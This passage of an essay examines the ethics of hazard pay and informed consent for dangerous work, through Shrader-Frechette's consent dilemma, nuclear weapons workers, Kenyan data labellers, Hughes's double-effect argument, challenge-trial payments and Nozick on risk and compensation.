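An employer who described every danger in full would lose recruits or have to pay them more, so employers have a reason to keep quiet. Shrader-Frechette gives the example of a Johns-Manville asbestos factory, where company doctors hid work-related illness for decades. She also quotes a 1983 book in which Viscusi concedes that he found no firms that told employees their average yearly risk of death. Firms most often told workers that, according to national statistics, they were safer on the job than at home.

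That message can mislead even if it is true, because it averages over all jobs, and a mine is much more dangerous than an average workplace. Homes also contain infants and very old people, who are more likely to die than working-age adults wherever they are. To judge whether mining is dangerous, a miner would need to compare it with other jobs done by people of similar age and health.

Viscusi thinks critics underestimate how much workers learn about a job's risks, even if they start out ignorant of them. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), he reports a survey at four chemical plants in which the workers' assessment of their accident risk equalled the published accident rate. He also attributes a third of all resignations in manufacturing to workers who learned about a job's risks and found the pay too low.

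Viscusi's evidence is strongest for accidents. Workers see colleagues lose fingers and hear about falls, but they cannot see radiation, and a cancer may appear decades after the exposure, when resigning no longer helps. Viscusi concedes that workers probably know less about health risks than about immediate safety risks. He adds that people who have never heard of a hazard usually treat its probability as zero. Work-related disease appears to kill many more Americans than workplace accidents do, so much of Shrader-Frechette's objection still applies.

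He also has evidence that workers' job choices reflect their general attitude to danger. In a sample from Oregon, he calculated that workers received an average of $48,000 in extra pay for each expected injury. Smokers received $26,000, and non-smokers who wore seat belts received $83,000. For an extra 1-in-100 chance of injury, that is $260 a year for a smoker and $830 for a non-smoker who wore a seat belt. This is what one would expect if people who mind danger less take risky work for less money. However, smoking is more common among people with less schooling and lower incomes, so part of the difference may reflect worse job offers.

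Shrader-Frechette says that workers in dangerous jobs typically think "it won't happen to me", much as Adam Smith said of young men choosing a trade. If so, a worker could know the hazards of a plant and still ignore them when deciding whether to work there. Research on risk perception only partly supports her. People tend to underestimate large risks but overestimate small ones, as Viscusi reports, and the yearly chance of dying in most jobs is small. But that research mostly measures people's estimates of how often things happen to people in general, and a worker can overestimate deaths from falling scaffolding while underestimating their own chance of being killed that way.

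### Background conditions and the consent dilemma

Background conditions are circumstances that affect whether a choice is voluntary. Shrader-Frechette mentions a free market and the existence of other jobs, and elsewhere treats an urgent need for money as another such condition. She takes the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair procedure produces a just result only when the surrounding institutions are just. A labour contract is such a procedure. On her view, two people who understand a dangerous job equally well can sign identical contracts for it, but if their circumstances differ, only one of them may have chosen it freely.

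In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) presents a "consent dilemma" for anyone who thinks that a risk is legitimate only if those exposed agree to it. The people best able to consent are well educated, understand remote and uncertain risks, and are not desperate for money, but they seldom take dangerous jobs. The people who do take them tend to be poor or have little schooling, so they are the least able to give the kind of consent that would make the risk legitimate.

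Test pilots and deep-sea divers are exceptions, since they often know exactly what could kill them. The general pattern is plausible, but it does not prove that poor workers choose involuntarily. Under the ordinary theory of hazard pay, people would also take fewer risks as they get richer. Similarly, poorer people rent smaller flats, but this alone does not show that they did not consent to the lease. To show that a worker's consent is defective, Shrader-Frechette needs to know what other options the worker had.

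In 1991 Shrader-Frechette wrote that people in Appalachia generally had no alternative to coal mining unless they left the region. The economy was not diversified, there was little training for other work, and corporations based elsewhere controlled 80 per cent of the land and mineral rights, as well as the only jobs. She argued that even if every miner were generously paid and perfectly informed, this monopsony would very likely prevent their choice from being wholly voluntary.

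Shrader-Frechette repeated the 80 per cent figure in 2001, but her main sources for it date from 1981. Coal mining employs far fewer people in Appalachia now than it did then, and hospitals, shops and schools employ many more than the mines do. Even in 1981, the claim that mining companies control the only jobs was probably too sweeping for the region as she defines it, which covers much of six states, though it fits some isolated coal towns better. Her argument would apply even if there were only one such town, because it concerns what follows if workers have no real alternative.

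Leaving the region was a possible alternative, and millions of people took it during the twentieth century. Whether it counts depends on how hard it was to leave. A single man of twenty with a cousin in Detroit could refuse the mine much more easily than a man of forty-five with a house nobody would buy. Shrader-Frechette does not say how good an alternative must be before a choice becomes "minimally voluntary", so it is hard to tell which of the two men her argument applies to.

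Shrader-Frechette also compares economically desperate workers with prisoners. Medical researchers once offered prisoners early release for taking part in risky experiments. Ethicists came to reject this because prison is so coercive that a prisoner's consent may not be free. She suggests that high wages may similarly cast doubt on whether desperate workers freely consent to dangerous jobs.

The comparison is closest where the employer helps keep the worker's options poor. The authorities who offer a prisoner release are also holding him. A firm that opens a factory in a poor town usually did not cause the town's poverty, and it gives residents a new choice. A coal company that owns most of the land and refuses to sell any to another employer is more like the prison authorities.

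Shrader-Frechette concludes in the 1991 book that risk evaluators must either abandon the traditional idea of free, informed consent or pay extra compensation to people who would otherwise be unlikely to consent. The second option is hard to reconcile with what she says about Appalachia. If generous pay could not make a miner's choice voluntary there, more pay could not do so either, because the miner would still have few other jobs to choose from. The extra pay might make the bargain fairer, which would be a good reason to pay it.

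### The test case of 600,000 nuclear weapons workers

Shrader-Frechette used as a case study the 600,000 current and former workers at the US Department of Energy's (DOE) nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. She expected them to be treated better than most workers. They worked for one of the world's richest governments or its contractors, and about a sixth of them belonged to a union, roughly the national share. If the conditions for informed consent failed here, they would probably also fail for workers with weaker protection.

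At the Mound plant in Miamisburg, Ohio, a contractor employed people to clean up dangerous materials, including actinium-227, a highly radioactive metal. The workers gave biological samples so that the contractor could check whether any of these materials had entered their bodies. Between 1991 and 1994, the contractor left the samples on a shelf and sent the workers in "without knowing what isotopes they were likely to encounter". When it analysed the samples, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227. The contractor kept the results from the Department of Energy (DOE) for another nine months.

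These details come from 1999 testimony to a House of Representatives committee. The 31 were the workers tested, not the plant's whole workforce, and a positive test alone does not show how large the dose was. The results do show that nobody on the job could have weighed the wage against the risk, because nobody knew the risk. In 1997 the DOE found that most of the serious problems remained. It fined the contractor $112,000, which Shrader-Frechette says is less than the ordinary workplace safety agency could have fined it for two days of such violations.

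Poor records made the same ignorance common at other sites. At Fernald, another weapons plant in Ohio, the operators claimed to have complete exposure data for only 150 of several thousand workers. They put the accuracy of their radiation monitors at plus or minus 100 per cent, so a true dose of 1,000 millirem could appear as anything from zero to 2,000. Contractors also applied "correction factors" that lowered the recorded doses, sometimes to below zero. The DOE often entered a zero when it had no measurement, so a worker with a zero on file might have received any dose, including a large one.

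Shrader-Frechette cites admissions by Department of Energy officials that workers who raised safety problems faced harassment and threats to their jobs and security clearances. The department made some of them see psychiatrists. In one three-year period, it also reimbursed contractors' lawyers for $50 million spent fighting workers' safety complaints. These practices limit workers' alternatives as well as their information about risks. A worker who must give up a career in the industry to leave a job, and who risks that career by complaining, has worse alternatives than the local job advertisements would suggest.

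In October 2000 Congress set up a compensation programme for workers made ill by radiation. Cram (2016), in *Living in Dose*, quotes Vice President Al Gore saying earlier that year that the administration was beginning "by admitting the government's mistakes". The programme recognised workers at more than 300 facilities. Because the records were so poor, President Clinton had promised that it would treat unknown doses as the maximum. The government paid these workers again after the harm, though it could have argued that they had already received hazard pay and accepted the risk. The second payment makes sense if the original bargain rested on missing or false information.

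The DOE case is less damaging to the exploitation-avoidance argument than it first appears. The argument requires workers to know the risks. The DOE's workers did not, so the argument's supporters can agree that the department exploited them. They would conclude that employers should measure doses properly and tell workers the results. Only workers' lack of alternatives could show that these measures would not be enough, and the evidence from Mound and Fernald is mainly about workers not knowing the risks.

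Shrader-Frechette (2002), in *Risky business*, examines a related defence of hazard pay, the "market-efficiency argument" that workers willingly trade safety for extra money. She concludes that it fails at least for US nuclear workers. A trade is efficient only if both sides know roughly what they are giving up, and workers do not know this when their samples have sat on a shelf for three years. She reaches the same conclusion about a "welfare argument" for letting workers trade health for jobs.

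### Data workers in Kenya

Her conditions also apply to psychological harm. Workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, and received a bonus because the material was explicit. OpenAI wanted the labels to train software that would keep such text away from the public. The arrangement therefore created a double standard by requiring workers to read the kind of material it was meant to keep from users.

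The bonus shows that Sama recognised the work as unpleasant, but not that recruits knew what months of such reading might do to them, which is hard to judge in advance even with an honest description. How freely they accepted the job also depends on their alternatives. A worker who could label street signs for slightly less money can refuse to label abuse much more easily than one who would otherwise have no income.

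Conditions for such workers remain poor. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans are still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association is organising them. More than 100 former workers are seeking redress for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Perrigo (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Anyone who now wins a claim against Sama may have to compete with other creditors for what is left, and for some workers the bonus may be the only compensation they ever get.

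A recent Kenyan court ruling could improve their background conditions by allowing outsourced workers to join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. A union could bargain for limits on how long anyone reads such material, or for the right to move to other tasks without losing pay. The right to refuse particular tasks would make the work more voluntary than a larger bonus would.

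### Whether informed consent is enough

Shrader-Frechette writes that even perfectly informed workers might have been forced into a job if they had no alternative or "needed the money". Defenders of hazard pay can reply that this standard for consent is too strict. Nearly everyone works because they need money, so the standard, taken literally, would make most employment contracts involuntary, whether or not the work was dangerous.

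She could answer that she means urgent need, such as that of a family facing eviction, and not the ordinary need for an income. This is a sensible reading, but it replaces a sharp distinction with a matter of degree. It also fits her criticism elsewhere in the 2001 article of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who calls some deaths "wholly voluntary" and others "wholly involuntary". Most choices lie between those extremes. On this reading, a worker with few options has consented less fully than one with many, so the wage bargain does less to justify the risk.

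Medicine provides a stronger objection. A patient with a burst appendix will probably die without an operation. The patient has only one acceptable option, needs it urgently and may be terrified, but can still give valid consent once the surgeon has explained the operation. Poor options therefore cannot invalidate consent by themselves, because if they did, surgeons could not get valid consent from patients who need surgery to survive.

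Now suppose the surgeon demands the patient's house as the fee. The patient may still understand the terms and prefer them to death. The surgeon does wrong by using the patient's desperation to get terms nobody else would accept. Many people would call this exploitation, and some would say the patient agreed to it voluntarily.

The same diagnosis may fit the coal town better than Shrader-Frechette's own. The miner's signature probably does show that the company is not forcing him to work, but his lack of alternatives lets it offer a more dangerous mine, or a smaller premium, than it could if it had to compete for him. Rawls's point about just institutions also concerns whether the outcome of a procedure is fair, not whether each participant acted voluntarily, and Shrader-Frechette moves between the two questions. Her argument still holds, because a premium that workers accept only because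 they have no better option is weak evidence that the risk is fair, but it becomes an argument about unfair terms as much as about consent.

### Whether workers would be worse off without the job

If a miner takes a dangerous job because every alternative is worse, an outsider who closes the mine in the name of the miner's freedom takes away his best option and leaves him with less money. This reply is a strong argument against a ban. It is also a reason to be careful with strict safety standards, since an employer may cut wages or staff to offset their cost.

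Suppose that better ventilation would cost a mine $1,000 a year for each miner, and that a miner, being poor, would give up at most $600 a year in pay to have it. If the mine is barely profitable, it must cut pay by the full $1,000 or shut down. A miner who keeps his job is $400 a year worse off by his own reckoning, and one who loses it may be much worse off. But suppose the mine makes $5,000 a year from each miner's work and a union contract fixes the wage. The company then pays for the ventilation and still makes $4,000 a year per miner, and each miner gets an improvement worth $600 a year to him without losing any pay.

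Whether a ventilation standard helps the miner depends partly on who ends up paying for it. A sole employer may have plenty of profit to buy ventilation, but it can recover some of the cost by paying a smaller hazard premium. A standard is most likely to help workers where a union or a minimum wage prevents this. The result also depends on what the miner knows. If he would value ventilation at $1,500 once he understood what the dust was doing to his lungs, the standard would leave him better off even if he paid for all of it.

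The reply does not fully address Shrader-Frechette's argument, because she does not propose to ban dangerous jobs. The reply compares a dangerous job with no job, whereas she objects to a double standard and asks why the job should be so much more dangerous than what the public will tolerate. At Mound, the contractor could have analysed the samples without dismissing anyone. A worker who gains from a bargain has a reason to accept it, even if the employer could reasonably have offered a safer one.

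### What the size of the premium cannot settle

The dispute over the wage studies is about whether workers are paid for danger, which is only part of the issue. If Dorman and Boden are right that most workers receive little or nothing for danger, the exploitation-avoidance argument fails for those workers because they have not been compensated. If Viscusi is right, workers are paid for danger, but whether they took the job voluntarily is still an open question.

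Workers with very little choice can receive a large premium for risk, as the higher pay for risk in American labour markets with few employers suggests. A mountain guide with a law degree, on the other hand, may freely accept poor pay for a dangerous job because she loves mountains and would be bored in an office. If we judged by the premium alone, she would seem more exploited than the only welder in a company town.

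The pay premium for risky work falls as local unemployment rises. This supports Shrader-Frechette's view that background conditions matter, but it doesn't establish how high unemployment must be before a worker's agreement stops counting.

### How much she concludes

Shrader-Frechette concludes that consent and compensation together are not enough to justify a double standard, which is a narrower claim than her language about injustice might suggest. She accepts that they make a questionable risk "less undesirable." A worker who knows about a hazard and receives $1,000 for it has less to complain about than one who doesn't know about it and receives nothing.

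Shrader-Frechette's example of non-therapeutic experimentation on human beings works against her argument. She says that if such an act is wrong, paying people or getting their consent does not make it right. But researchers regularly test new drugs on healthy, paid volunteers who gain no medical benefit, and most people think this is acceptable when the risks are modest and the volunteers understand them. The same tests would be seriously wrong without consent, so consent makes most of the moral difference here, although it would not excuse an experiment likely to kill the volunteers.

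Shrader-Frechette's comparison with doctors is more useful. The law requires doctors to obtain informed consent from their patients, and she notes that no comparable law guarantees the background conditions for informed consent at work. She thinks the case for hazard pay would be "much stronger" if society recognised a duty to try to secure those conditions. But the comparison supports a duty to inform workers more strongly than a duty to provide them with alternatives, because a doctor must explain the available treatments and is not at fault if there is only one.

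Six years later, Shrader-Frechette (2007) proposed a way to improve the information. *Trimming Exposure Data, Putting Radiation Workers at Risk* calls for a national registry of radiation doses, beginning with each worker's cumulative total. If risk rises in proportion to total dose, a worker who has spent years at several plants needs that total, not just this year's dose at the current plant, to know how much risk the job has added.

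A registry could have helped the workers at Mound if someone had analysed their samples, but it would do little for a miner who already knows the dangers and has nowhere else to work. Shrader-Frechette attributed the lack of alternatives in Appalachia to an undiversified economy, a shortage of job training and concentrated land ownership. A mine operator cannot fix those problems by raising wages or handing out safety leaflets.

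## Whether paying for danger can be wrong when the worker chooses freely

American tree care companies hire contract climbers for the most dangerous trees instead of sending their own. The contractors' daily rates are substantially higher, but paying them costs less than the precautions that would make the climbs safer. These climbers are highly skilled, presumably know what can go wrong in a tree, and could take safer climbing jobs, so Shrader-Frechette's complaints about ignorance and poor alternatives do not apply. In *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (2018), the philosopher Robert Hughes argues that companies still should not hire people on these terms. Part of the higher pay makes up for the lack of benefits in contract work, and his description of the trade comes from an interview with one arborist, but his argument requires only that some jobs are like this.

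### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Hughes starts from the doctrine of double effect, a traditional and disputed moral principle that intended harm needs a much stronger justification than harm someone foresees but doesn't intend. For example, a strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians so that fear will end the war sooner. Both foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them as a means to victory.

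Hughes defends the doctrine using Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone's humanity, including your own, merely as a means. On his reading, you do this when you use people for your purposes in a way they could not rationally consent to. People with plans for the future cannot rationally agree to die, because they would have to be alive to carry the plans out. Injury is less final, but a healthy body helps with almost all the duties that everyone will face and cannot yet predict. So people can rationally accept serious injury as a means only when it lets them fulfil an important duty that is already clear. Anyone who intends another person's death or serious injury as a means is therefore normally treating that person merely as a means. Someone who only foresees the harm may be callous, but is not using the harm as a means.

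Hughes extends the same reasoning to risk. A factory pollutes a river while making its goods, and a medical researcher puts a very low dose of a toxin into a town's water to see whether disease rates change. The researcher may hope that nobody falls ill, but her study depends on people being exposed, while the factory manager could have made his whole plan without thinking about the pollution's effects. Hughes concludes that the researcher intends the risk and the manager merely foresees it.

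Conclusions about harm are harder to extend to risk than this pair of cases suggests. Certain death ends all of a person's plans, but a 1-in-10,000 risk of death almost always leaves them intact, and the money earned by taking it may advance them. Hughes holds that people can rationally intend a risk of death only as a means of preventing death. Yet he does not object to their taking the same risk as a side effect of a holiday, though it endangers their future just as much. The moral difference must therefore come entirely from treating the risk as useful.

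### How hazard pay turns a risk into a means

Hughes compares three drives up the same mountain road, which has sharp curves, steep drops and no guardrails, during a storm.

In Vacation Drive, a couple goes up to a cabin because they do not want to postpone their holiday. The danger doesn't benefit them and is only an obstacle.

In Luxury Delivery, the couple has reached the cabin but forgotten the truffles for dinner. A courier who has plenty of work on safer routes agrees to bring some for 50 per cent more than the normal fee. The extra money is his only reason to choose this drive over another, and he gets it by facing the danger. Hughes therefore says the courier intends the risk as a means to higher pay.

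In Emergency Delivery, a clinic on the mountain is running out of medical supplies, and a courier again asks for 50 per cent extra. This courier may be making the trip to help the patients and want the premium only because the deal would be unfair without it. Hughes compares him to someone who will join a camping trip only if there is coffee each morning, but who is not going camping to get coffee.

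The same goes for hazard pay built into the wage, as long as everyone involved knows that a similar but safer job pays less. Contract climbing fits the pattern of Luxury Delivery because it uses the same skills as ordinary climbing, and the higher pay is the only reason to choose the more dangerous work.

So far this criticism applies only to the courier. Hughes gives two arguments for extending it to the people who hire him. One is that it is wrong to invite people to do something they would almost certainly do only from a wrongful motive. This assumes that people have duties to themselves, which many philosophers doubt, because a person who owes a duty to himself could presumably release himself from it. Hughes replies that some duties cannot be waived, such as the duty not to enslave anyone. He adds that worries about paternalism are reasons not to enforce duties to oneself, but they don't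 show that such duties don't exist. He leaves open whether the law should forbid the job offers he condemns.

The other argument does not rely on such duties. When people make an agreement, they jointly intend that each will do their part. If the couple offers the premium only because of the danger, and the courier goes only because of the premium, then the couple and the courier both intend that he face the danger as the way to earn it. The couple therefore intends a risk to someone else's life to get truffles.

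Even this argument assumes that the doctrine applies to people who consent. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a revised version that covers only harm done to others without their consent, and neither the couple nor the courier violates that version. Hughes sees no good reason for the restriction. But anyone who thinks terror bombing is wrong mainly because of what it does to unwilling victims has a reason to accept it, and will find the truffle delivery much less troubling.

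### Which jobs an employer may offer

Hughes first concludes that a job's purpose and content affect whether anyone may offer it. Employers may normally offer a job dangerous enough to need a wage premium only if workers have a good reason besides the premium to prefer it to safer work. A firefighter could have become a schoolteacher, but can reasonably choose firefighting because society needs it. An athlete can value playing football full time, and a skydiving instructor can value giving other people the thrill. Fishing and logging meet this condition because people need food and wood.

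A mine that produces purely ornamental gemstones fails the test if its workers could support their families in safer jobs that use similar skills. The owners must either make the mine safe enough to recruit workers without a hazard premium or stop mining. They cannot justify the job by finding an unusual applicant who loves dangerous gemstone mines.

Employers do not have to find out why each applicant wants the job, since applicants are unlikely to answer honestly. The offer is not wrong as long as someone could have a reasonable motive for accepting it other than the premium. This holds even if a fisherman takes the job only for the money, although Hughes would say that he has chosen badly.

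It is hard to decide which wants are important enough. Hughes allows reasonable people to disagree and rules out only some wants, such as the desire for status symbols. He accepts skydiving but not truffles, though a courier who loves good food might do the reverse. A test lenient enough to avoid imposing one person's tastes on everyone's work would permit almost any job.

Blaming the premium may also seem odd, since a courier who made the truffle run for the normal fee would be worse off. Hughes can answer that fair pay is a separate requirement, and that an informed courier with other work would not accept the lower fee anyway. Cutting the premium would not fix the offer, because the work would still be too dangerous for anyone to have a good reason to do it.

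### Safety measures that pay cannot replace

The second conclusion applies even to essential work. When a job can be done more safely at greater expense, employers cannot normally justify choosing the cheaper way by paying workers more, even if the workers would rather have the money. Hughes lets employers consider the cost of a safety measure in three circumstances: when workers need hazard pay to meet basic needs, when the measure makes so little difference that workers would not mind going without it, and when the measure would make a socially necessary industry unviable.

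The profitable mine from the ventilation example could offer each miner $700 a year instead of ventilation that costs $1,000 and that a fully informed miner values at $600. The miner would be $100 better off by his own valuation and the company would save $300, which an economist would call a Pareto improvement. Hughes would forbid the offer if the miner can meet his basic needs without the $700, because the money is the only reason to accept the dustier mine. The main drawback of Hughes's view is that it blocks some bargains that each side thinks would leave it better off, so it depends heavily on the claim that people cannot rationally make such bargains with their health.

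American law sometimes reaches a similar result. Prolonged exposure to cotton dust causes brown lung disease, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld rules that required more protection than the industry considered cost-effective. The precautions had to be feasible, meaning that the industry could adopt them and survive. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, points out that such standards are common in American law and defends them against the view that regulation should simply maximise welfare. These laws show that whole industries can operate under a rule close to Hughes's, though they don't prove him right, since legislators could have adopted them because workers are poorly informed.

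His standard would change more in countries with weak safety laws. Construction firms in many developing countries still expose workers to asbestos because fines cost less than protection. If the workers could feed their families without a hazard premium, Hughes would require a firm building ordinary housing to take every precaution that still let it build, and a firm building luxury flats to protect its workers or close.

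### Workers who need the money

Hughes makes an exception for some people who need hazard pay. Workers may intend a risk of death only if they need the money to keep themselves or their families alive, which can include saving for old age if they would have no other way to survive. They may intend a risk of injury only if the money serves a clear duty, such as paying for a child's medical care. Paying for university is not enough, because parents can support their children's education in less dangerous ways. Since most jobs that can maim can also kill, the rule for risks of death will usually apply.

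Hughes's exception is in tension with Shrader-Frechette's view of need. She thinks urgent need makes a worker's consent less voluntary, so the wage does less to justify the risk. Hughes thinks the same need can make an otherwise impermissible offer permissible. If a father enters the gemstone mine because his children would otherwise starve, Shrader-Frechette would consider his consent some of the weakest in the labour market, but Hughes would consider his children's need one of the few good reasons to be there.

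The two views are partly compatible. Hughes still requires valid consent, fair pay and reasonable efforts to reduce the danger, and says employers should not tempt a worker who could subsist on a moderately risky job into a very risky one. An employer also needs positive evidence that many applicants are desperate. Shrader-Frechette does not propose closing dangerous workplaces to people who need the jobs. But the exception means that a mine might be unable to hire ethically in a country with good welfare benefits, yet be free to hire in one without them. That is defensible because it avoids taking away someone's only income. It also gives the mine's owners a reason to look for poor countries, where preventing exploitation would depend mostly on the requirement of fair pay.

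### Whether the courier intends the risk or only the drive

Suppose the storm clears just after the couple and the courier agree on a price. The courier drives up a dry road, collects the full fee and is delighted. He never wanted the danger, and his plan works without it, which suggests that he intended only to make the delivery. The terror bomber's plan, by contrast, would fail if all the civilians reached shelter, because it depends on harming them.

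In *Dangerous Work, Intention, and the Ethics of Hazard Pay*, Bailey (2020) addresses this weak point by questioning the argument's central claim, that workers like the courier intend the foreseeable risks as a means to the premium. He then develops an account of what a means is that makes the claim plausible, which supports Hughes's strict position.

Such a repair must count more things as means than the dry-road test does. It could count any feature of an action that someone is paid for. The couple pays extra because the drive is dangerous, and the courier knows it, so the danger is part of what he is selling. But this can include too much. A builder might charge more for night work because the neighbours will complain, and it would be strange to say that he intends the complaints.

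But a narrow account of means creates a problem for the doctrine of double effect itself. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber strictly needs the enemy only to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. He would not mind if they then turned out to be alive. Anyone who says that he intends their deaths must therefore accept a fairly broad account of means. Hughes can reply that his argument is no weaker than the doctrine it comes from, though this will not persuade people who reject the doctrine because of this problem.

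### What a wage bargain shows about the value of a life

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, objects to what economists infer from these bargains. According to Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, she holds that people value things in different ways and that markets suit only some of those ways. *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* (Anderson, 1993) argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that cost-benefit analysis ignores their roles in public life. On this view, a worker's choice between wages and risk does not show how she values her life.

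A mother might join a fishing crew for an extra $2,000 a year because she feels responsible for keeping her children in their home. An economist would divide the money by the added risk of death to get a value of a statistical life, but she was expressing care for her children. She might be furious if the boat's owner saved $2,000 by leaving the life jackets ashore, even if that added the same risk. She might also vote for strict safety rules that she would never have paid for from her own wages. If her attitude to a risk depends on who creates it and why, no single rate of dollars per unit of risk can describe it.

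Economists reply that the rate is not the price of a life. *Your Money or Your Life*, a New Republic review of a book by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point. *The Value of Saving a Life*, an early study of pay in risky occupations, accepts that attitudes to risk differ. The mother did accept the risk for $2,000, whatever her reasons. A government with a limited budget also has to compare safety with other goods somehow.

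This reply is weaker when an agency uses her rate to value the risk from air pollution that her neighbours breathe. Nobody has offered them a job in return for breathing it, so taking the risk doesn't help them support their children. To justify using her rate this way, an economist has to show that people would accept similar amounts for both risks, and wage data alone cannot show that.

Anderson's point does not imply that the mother or her employer did anything wrong. If anything, it makes her choice look more admirable than Hughes's theory does. Hughes would let her take a job that could kill her for the premium only if her family's survival depended on it, and keeping a particular home might not qualify.

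### Paying research volunteers

Hughes came to the subject as a fellow at the US National Institutes of Health. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he noticed there how differently people treat risk in medical research and in business. People usually think informed consent, fair pay and reasonable precautions are enough in business, but medical ethics also requires a study that endangers volunteers without treating them to have some potential value to society. Hughes's mentor at the institutes, Alan Wertheimer, used this contrast to criticise the social value requirement, partly because no one applies it to factories. Hughes agrees that the two fields should share a standard, but thinks medicine has the right one.

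Research ethics has also resisted paying volunteers for risk. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences recommend payment for time and inconvenience but not for danger, so volunteers in a risky ten-day study would get no more than those in a safe one. The US Food and Drug Administration tells ethics committees not to count payment as a benefit that offsets a study's risks, so researchers cannot make an excessively dangerous trial acceptable by raising the payment.

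The usual worry is "undue inducement," in which a large sum may lead people to ignore dangers or hide a medical condition that would exclude them. Poor people would also be the most likely to accept. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested part of this worry in 2021 by randomly varying the payments offered for joining two real trials. They found no evidence that larger sums made people less sensitive to risk. Both trials were fairly safe, though, so the result may not hold for dangerous ones.

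The rule has been questioned most in human challenge trials, where researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine faster than they could by waiting for people to catch the disease. In 2021 a team in London gave the coronavirus to 36 adults under 30, who received about £4,500 each, and none became seriously ill. Olivia Grimwade, Julian Savulescu and colleagues argued in *Payment in challenge studies* (2020) that volunteers should be paid for risk as well as for time, pain and inconvenience, because otherwise they receive nothing for what makes their contribution unusual. They also found that a representative sample of the British public favoured paying for risk, while experts on challenge trials were divided. The bioethicist Søren Holm disagreed with paying for risk in a 2021 commentary subtitled *No Reason to Change*.

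Research is treated differently from ordinary work partly for practical reasons. Ethics committees review each trial in advance, which would be impossible for every job. Doctors also act directly on a volunteer's body, and medical research has a history of serious abuses. These are good reasons to supervise research more closely, but they do not explain why a volunteer should be paid nothing for a danger that would earn a tree climber extra pay.

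Hughes's theory suggests a way to reconcile the two practices by changing both. Employers would have to ask, as researchers already do, whether a dangerous job's purpose could justify its danger. Researchers could pay volunteers for risk, provided the study gave them a good reason to join besides the money. A vaccine trial would then resemble the emergency delivery, but the researchers still could not pay volunteers extra to go without a doctor on call.

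This solution fits challenge trials less well than other research. In an ordinary drug trial, side effects are possible but unwanted, whereas a challenge trial cannot work unless people are exposed to the disease. Even if the volunteers have good motives, the researchers intend that exposure, much like the scientist who put a toxin in the water, though the volunteers have agreed to it. A trial that could save many lives from a deadly virus may meet Hughes's requirement of a very great good. A trial that infects students with a common cold probably does not, because nobody has a clear duty to catch one. Researchers have infected informed volunteers with colds for decades, and to allow such studies, Hughes would have to let consent count for more when the intended harm is small.

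## Whether compensation can take the place of consent

A tree climber has at least agreed to do a dangerous job, and so has a miner with no other offer, though that agreement may be worth little. A farmer who lives under a flight path and people who live downwind of a chimney have not agreed to their exposure, so money would have to make it acceptable without their consent.

### The paralysis problem

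A right not to be put at risk by others without consent seems natural, but taken strictly it would forbid almost everything people do. Driving to work endangers others because brakes sometimes fail, and using a kettle endangers the neighbours because a fault can start a fire. A commuter who drives past 5,000 people each morning would need permission from all of them, and a single refusal would rule out the drive. Usually the commuter could not even identify everyone whose permission was needed. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

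Believers in natural rights cannot easily solve this problem by ignoring small risks, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, himself one of them, explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Their tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If we measure a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, a one-in-a-million chance of destroying $10,000 worth of someone's property also comes to a penny, so the person who creates that risk seems to violate the owner's rights just as the thief does. Nozick finds it hard to see a principled way to set a higher threshold.

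*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) accepts a right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose you suddenly need a little of a drug to stay alive, and your neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty. You may take some, but you will owe her for it. The debt suggests that you infringed her right even though you did nothing wrong. McCarthy thinks risks work the same way. The worse an activity makes someone's prospects, the more good it must do to be permissible. If a Sunday drive puts a man at a one-in-a-million risk of death, the driver's pleasure is enough to justify it. Exposing him to high levels of radiation would normally be wrong whatever good came of it, unless he agreed.

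McCarthy would not exempt small risks altogether, because they add up. In his example, a man can dump a noxious chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. Using the river puts each person at lower risk but causes one death on average, while using the pond almost certainly causes none. A rule that only high risks infringe rights could forbid using the pond and allow using the river.

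This avoids the paralysis, though McCarthy leaves it largely to intuition how much good is enough. But it gives compensation only a secondary role. The drive is permissible because of the good it does, and anything the driver owes Jones is owed afterwards.

### Nozick's proposal to act and pay

Nozick gives payment a larger role. He describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross if the person agrees, and asks whether they may also cross it without agreement if they pay full compensation. Allowing this would let people act without first getting consent from everyone they put at risk. The commuter would not have to find and ask 5,000 people, as long as he could compensate any of them he hit.

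Nozick thinks this goes too far as a general licence. One problem is that full compensation gives the whole profit to the person who crosses the boundary. If the factory with the chimney may act first and pay its 10,000 neighbours the $1,000 that each would accept, it keeps the remaining $5 million of its gain. If it had to ask first, the neighbours could hold out for anything up to $1,500 each. Nozick calls the price that bargaining would have produced "market compensation", and says the best way to discover it is to let people bargain.

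Fear is another problem. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the money was worth the injury. But he would spend the next month afraid if a stranger told him, "I might break your arm this month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do." A stranger who might take his car on similar terms would not frighten him in this way. An attacker could pay his victim extra for the fear, but if the law allowed assaults as long as the victim was compensated, many people who were never attacked would still be afraid, and nobody would compensate them.

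Nozick admits that this fear is puzzling, since by assumption the injury and the compensation together are no worse than being left alone. He suggests that people fear the broken arm itself, however they judge the two together.

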